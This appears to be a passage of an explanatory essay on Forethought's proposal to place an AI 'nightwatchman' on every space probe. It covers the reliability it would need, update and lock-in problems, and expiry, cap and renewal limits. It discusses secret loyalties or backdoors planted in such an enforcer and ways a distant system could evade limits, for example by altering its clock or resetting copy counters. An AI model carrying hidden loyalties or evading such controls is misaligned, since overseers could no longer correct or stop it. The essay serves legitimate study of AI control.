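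Forethought gives three reasons for the prohibitions. Settlers might waste enormous resources racing one another to new stars. One settlement might start a disaster that destroys all the others, as Stone feared. A settlement might also create vast suffering that nobody elsewhere could stop. News of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, so the enforcer must already be there.

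The scheme would work as follows:

1. People agree on a short code and on the design of the nightwatchman. Forethought accepts that this may delay the first launches, perhaps until technology is close to its limits and people know what the dangers are.
2. Each probe carries a nightwatchman, which keeps a decisive advantage over everyone in the new settlement. It watches the growth of industry and inspects any new superintelligence, which must either share its aims or be too weak to interfere.
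3. The nightwatchman stops anyone from breaking the code. To do so, it checks how people use computers and other important resources.
4. It lets another probe leave only if that probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys the rules against racing. The copies therefore spread at the same speed as the settlements.
5. Legitimate authorities send changes to the code, for example after a vote or after someone discovers a new way to cause a disaster.

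The nightwatchman could also enforce voluntary contracts and perhaps collect taxes. If someone on Earth made a bargain with someone in the Andromeda galaxy, news of any cheating would take more than two million years to arrive. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both kept the bargain.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* exempts, in its footnotes, probes that travel very slowly or cannot replicate, because they pose no comparable threat. For other probes, the rule must take effect before the launch of the first one that could win a race or start a galactic disaster, since earlier settlers could outrun or overpower nightwatchmen sent later. Nobody knows exactly what capabilities a probe would need to do either.

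### Where the idea came from

Forethought took the proposal from a space governance supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement mentions nightwatchmen as one way to stop settlers from launching probes to seize others' resources. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project kept such matters out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

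The supplement's nightwatchmen would protect a system of property. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes tradable claims to space resources, with a possible waiting period before people could sell theirs. Another option is to distribute 10% of the resources at first, 10% more after a century and 10% more after a millennium. The critic would ban sales altogether, citing Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control. Gradual distribution helps with safety as well as fairness, because people can correct the rules between rounds and nobody has to win everything in the first race.

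*On owning galaxies* questions the premise, calling it strange to plan the ownership of galaxies when a superhuman AI might wipe out the owners. A commenter replied that an AI could be aligned in the sense of following its company's specification, in which case property might survive. The nightwatchman also depends on an AI being able to follow a specification reliably, since otherwise it could not enforce one.

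A year earlier, Neyman had described a nightwatchman for the Earth that would prevent invasions, large biological attacks and the creation of rival superintelligences, and block premature claims to space. He later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022. The Earth version is easier to correct than the one for probes because the major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus, and people could see what it did. Retirement might still be difficult. One commenter pointed out that, with war ruled out, the existing arrangement would continue if negotiations failed, so whichever country did best under it could refuse to change it.

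### How reliable it would have to be

Forethought first asks for 100% reliability, then explains in a footnote that it means few enough failures that the expected number across all settlements and the whole future is far below one. Suppose nightwatchmen guard 100 billion star systems for a billion years each. That is 10²⁰ system-years. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, each could fail at a rate of no more than

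0.01 / 10²⁰ = 10⁻²² per year.

Builders would need about 3 × 10²² years of trials without a failure to show this by testing, according to the rule of three. Even with a billion simulated copies running at once, the trials would take about 30 trillion years, roughly 2,000 times the age of the universe. Testing therefore cannot supply the evidence, and Forethought relies instead on backups, error correction and formal verification. But error correction protects only the stored code, not how the nightwatchman interprets it.

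The three prohibitions also differ in how well anyone could specify them. A rule against fast unauthorised launches refers to things that instruments can measure, such as mass and speed. A rule against destroying the universe requires knowing every experiment that could destroy it. A rule against astronomical suffering requires a test for which beings, including artificial ones, suffer, and nobody has one. A proof might cover the first rule long before the other two.

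### Updates and lock-in

A nightwatchman that accepts new rules can correct old mistakes, but an impostor might also send it rules. Digital signatures would help only if nobody stole the keys or broke the method over thousands of years. A genuine change approved by a vote on Earth would take effect after about four years at Proxima Centauri and after tens of thousands of years across the galaxy. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages. Forethought hopes few changes will be needed, because scientists should have discovered most of the dangers before anyone leaves.

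That hope applies better to changes in knowledge than to changes in values. Forethought lists lock-in as the first objection to its own proposal. A long or rigid code could prevent moral progress forever, and it would have been bad if an earlier government had been able to do that. But a short or easily altered code would let offenders find gaps or change the rules. Forethought answers that the alternatives, such as an AI that makes every important decision itself, lock in more. The proposal still locks in a great deal compared with launching nothing.

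Forethought also accepts that the surveillance might have to be extensive. A nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial site in a star system to detect dangerous weapons and secret launches. Some people would find life under such surveillance less valuable, however narrow the code the nightwatchmen enforced. As a partial remedy, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the settled galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. This would end the surveillance for most of the future, but also the protection against suffering.

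### One design or many

If every nightwatchman has the same flaw, every settlement is exposed to it. Builders could use several designs, but each new design might have a flaw of its own. Suppose each has a 1% chance. With one shared design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail together. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The chance that all ten are flawed is 1 in 10²⁰. The better arrangement depends on whether the harm spreads. If a flawed nightwatchman ruins only its own settlement, and each design guards a tenth of the settlements, the expected loss is 1% of them either way. Using ten designs then replaces a small chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing a tenth, which most people would prefer. If a single failure could destroy everything, as vacuum decay would, ten designs raise the risk of total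 loss from 1% to as much as 9.6%. So diverse designs are better for enforcing the prohibition on suffering, while a single very reliable design is better for enforcing the prohibition on galactic disasters.

Builders could avoid part of this dilemma by putting three different designs on each probe and letting the majority decide. If flaws in the designs were independent, the probability that at least two of the three were flawed would be about 0.03%. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program gives reason to doubt that independence. If there is a 0.5% chance that all three designs share a misunderstanding of the code, the probability of a flawed majority cannot fall below 0.5%, however many designs the builders add. For the Earth, Neyman suggests having one system propose an action, another check that it is within the limits, and a third carry it out. This guards against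 abuse of power but also lets each system block necessary action.

### Whether the trust problem moves to the nightwatchman's builders

A nightwatchman is itself a system released beyond oversight, and its builders give it more power than anything else in the settlement. It would be the best place to plant a secret loyalty, because every settlement would install it, every new probe would carry a copy, and it would be required to suppress any system strong enough to oppose it.

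The proposal reduces the number of builders that people have to trust. With nightwatchmen, everyone depends mainly on one project, which all countries could examine before the first launch, rather than on the builders of every powerful AI in every settlement, including those that do not exist yet. A narrow code should also be easier to check than the aims of a general agent, but more depends on getting that one check right.

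The exchange can be worthwhile even if the nightwatchman is imperfect. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25% for the probability that someone with the most advanced possible technology could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. If it is possible and there are enough ungoverned settlements, someone probably will, so the risk without nightwatchmen is about 25%. Suppose a sound nightwatchman always prevents the disaster, while a flawed one does as much harm as the disaster would. Nightwatchmen then reduce the total risk as long as the chance of a shared flaw is below 25%. If triggering vacuum decay is impossible, they add the risk of a flaw and give no protection against that disaster.

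This comparison assumes that ungoverned settlement is the alternative. If people can still wait, a 10% chance of a flawed nightwatchman is too great a risk, since waiting does little harm unless a careless rival is close to launching. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It also thinks nobody should trust a present-day government with this kind of surveillance.

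Those guarantees have to convince rivals as well as builders. Neyman proposes that the major powers first negotiate the nightwatchman's duties, then observe its training closely enough to be sure the system follows the agreed text and contains no backdoor. He suspects they would get only about half of that assurance. If they could not agree on one system, the United States and China could each build a nightwatchman to watch the other. Each country would have some protection against the other's hidden loyalties, but two equally powerful nightwatchmen might disagree about whether an act was forbidden, and somebody would have to settle the dispute.

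The nightwatchman therefore shifts the trust problem to its builders and concentrates it in one place, where inspectors have a better chance of dealing with it. It still requires verification methods that nobody yet has. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo, whose group proposed the larger plan, estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow that plan.

### Expiry dates, caps and renewals

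Simpler limits would control how long a system runs or how far it spreads, without requiring anyone to judge its conduct.

| Limit | How it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry by software | A clock or counter shuts the system down | The system alters the clock |
| Expiry by power | The probe carries fuel that decays and cannot make more | It learns to build another power source |
| Generation cap | Each copy counts how many copies came before it | A copying fault or a deliberate change resets the count |
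| Withheld parts | The probe carries a fixed stock of a part that it cannot make | It learns to make the part |
| Renewable permission | The system stops unless it keeps receiving signed messages from home | Someone forges the messages, or home falls silent |

Physical limits are harder to evade than instructions. The plutonium in many deep-space probes loses half its power every 88 years, so about 9% remains after 300 years, and no software change can restore the rest. Withholding parts could limit replication in a similar way. If a probe carried 100 processors and could not make more, it could supply at most 100 descendants in total, no matter how badly they copied their generation counters. But the more general a probe's intelligence and factory are, the less anyone can rely on it being unable to make what it lacks, so these limits suit a narrow machine much better than an AGI.

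Requiring a distant system to renew its permission to operate restores a little oversight. Suppose a system near Proxima Centauri needs a new permission from Earth every year. If it misbehaves, the news takes 4.25 years to reach Earth, and people there then stop sending permissions. The last permission sent may take another 4.25 years to arrive, and it lasts a year. The system therefore stops within about nine and a half years of misbehaving, plus the time people take to decide. This helps only with slow harm, and only if the system reports its conduct honestly. It also ends the mission if people on Earth die out or lose interest, which some senders would consider a flaw and others the purpose of the limit.

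These limits don't prevent harm that happens within the permitted time and number of copies, and a machine that could trigger vacuum decay would need only one attempt. They may be most useful for keeping early probes below the level at which Forethought would require a nightwatchman. A country could license a survey probe with no factory, a decaying power source and a narrow program, and refuse anything more capable until it had better evidence.

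Permissions can expire too. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, from Forethought, gives the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Other countries joined more readily because the American-led arrangement was temporary. Forethought also wants countries to agree on a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that rules out grabbing resources. Governments could combine the two ideas in a temporary ban on self-replicating probes, with a fixed date for reviewing it. They would also need to decide whether the ban continues if the review ends without agreement, because if it lapsed, a country that wanted to launch could obstruct the talks until the ban ran out.
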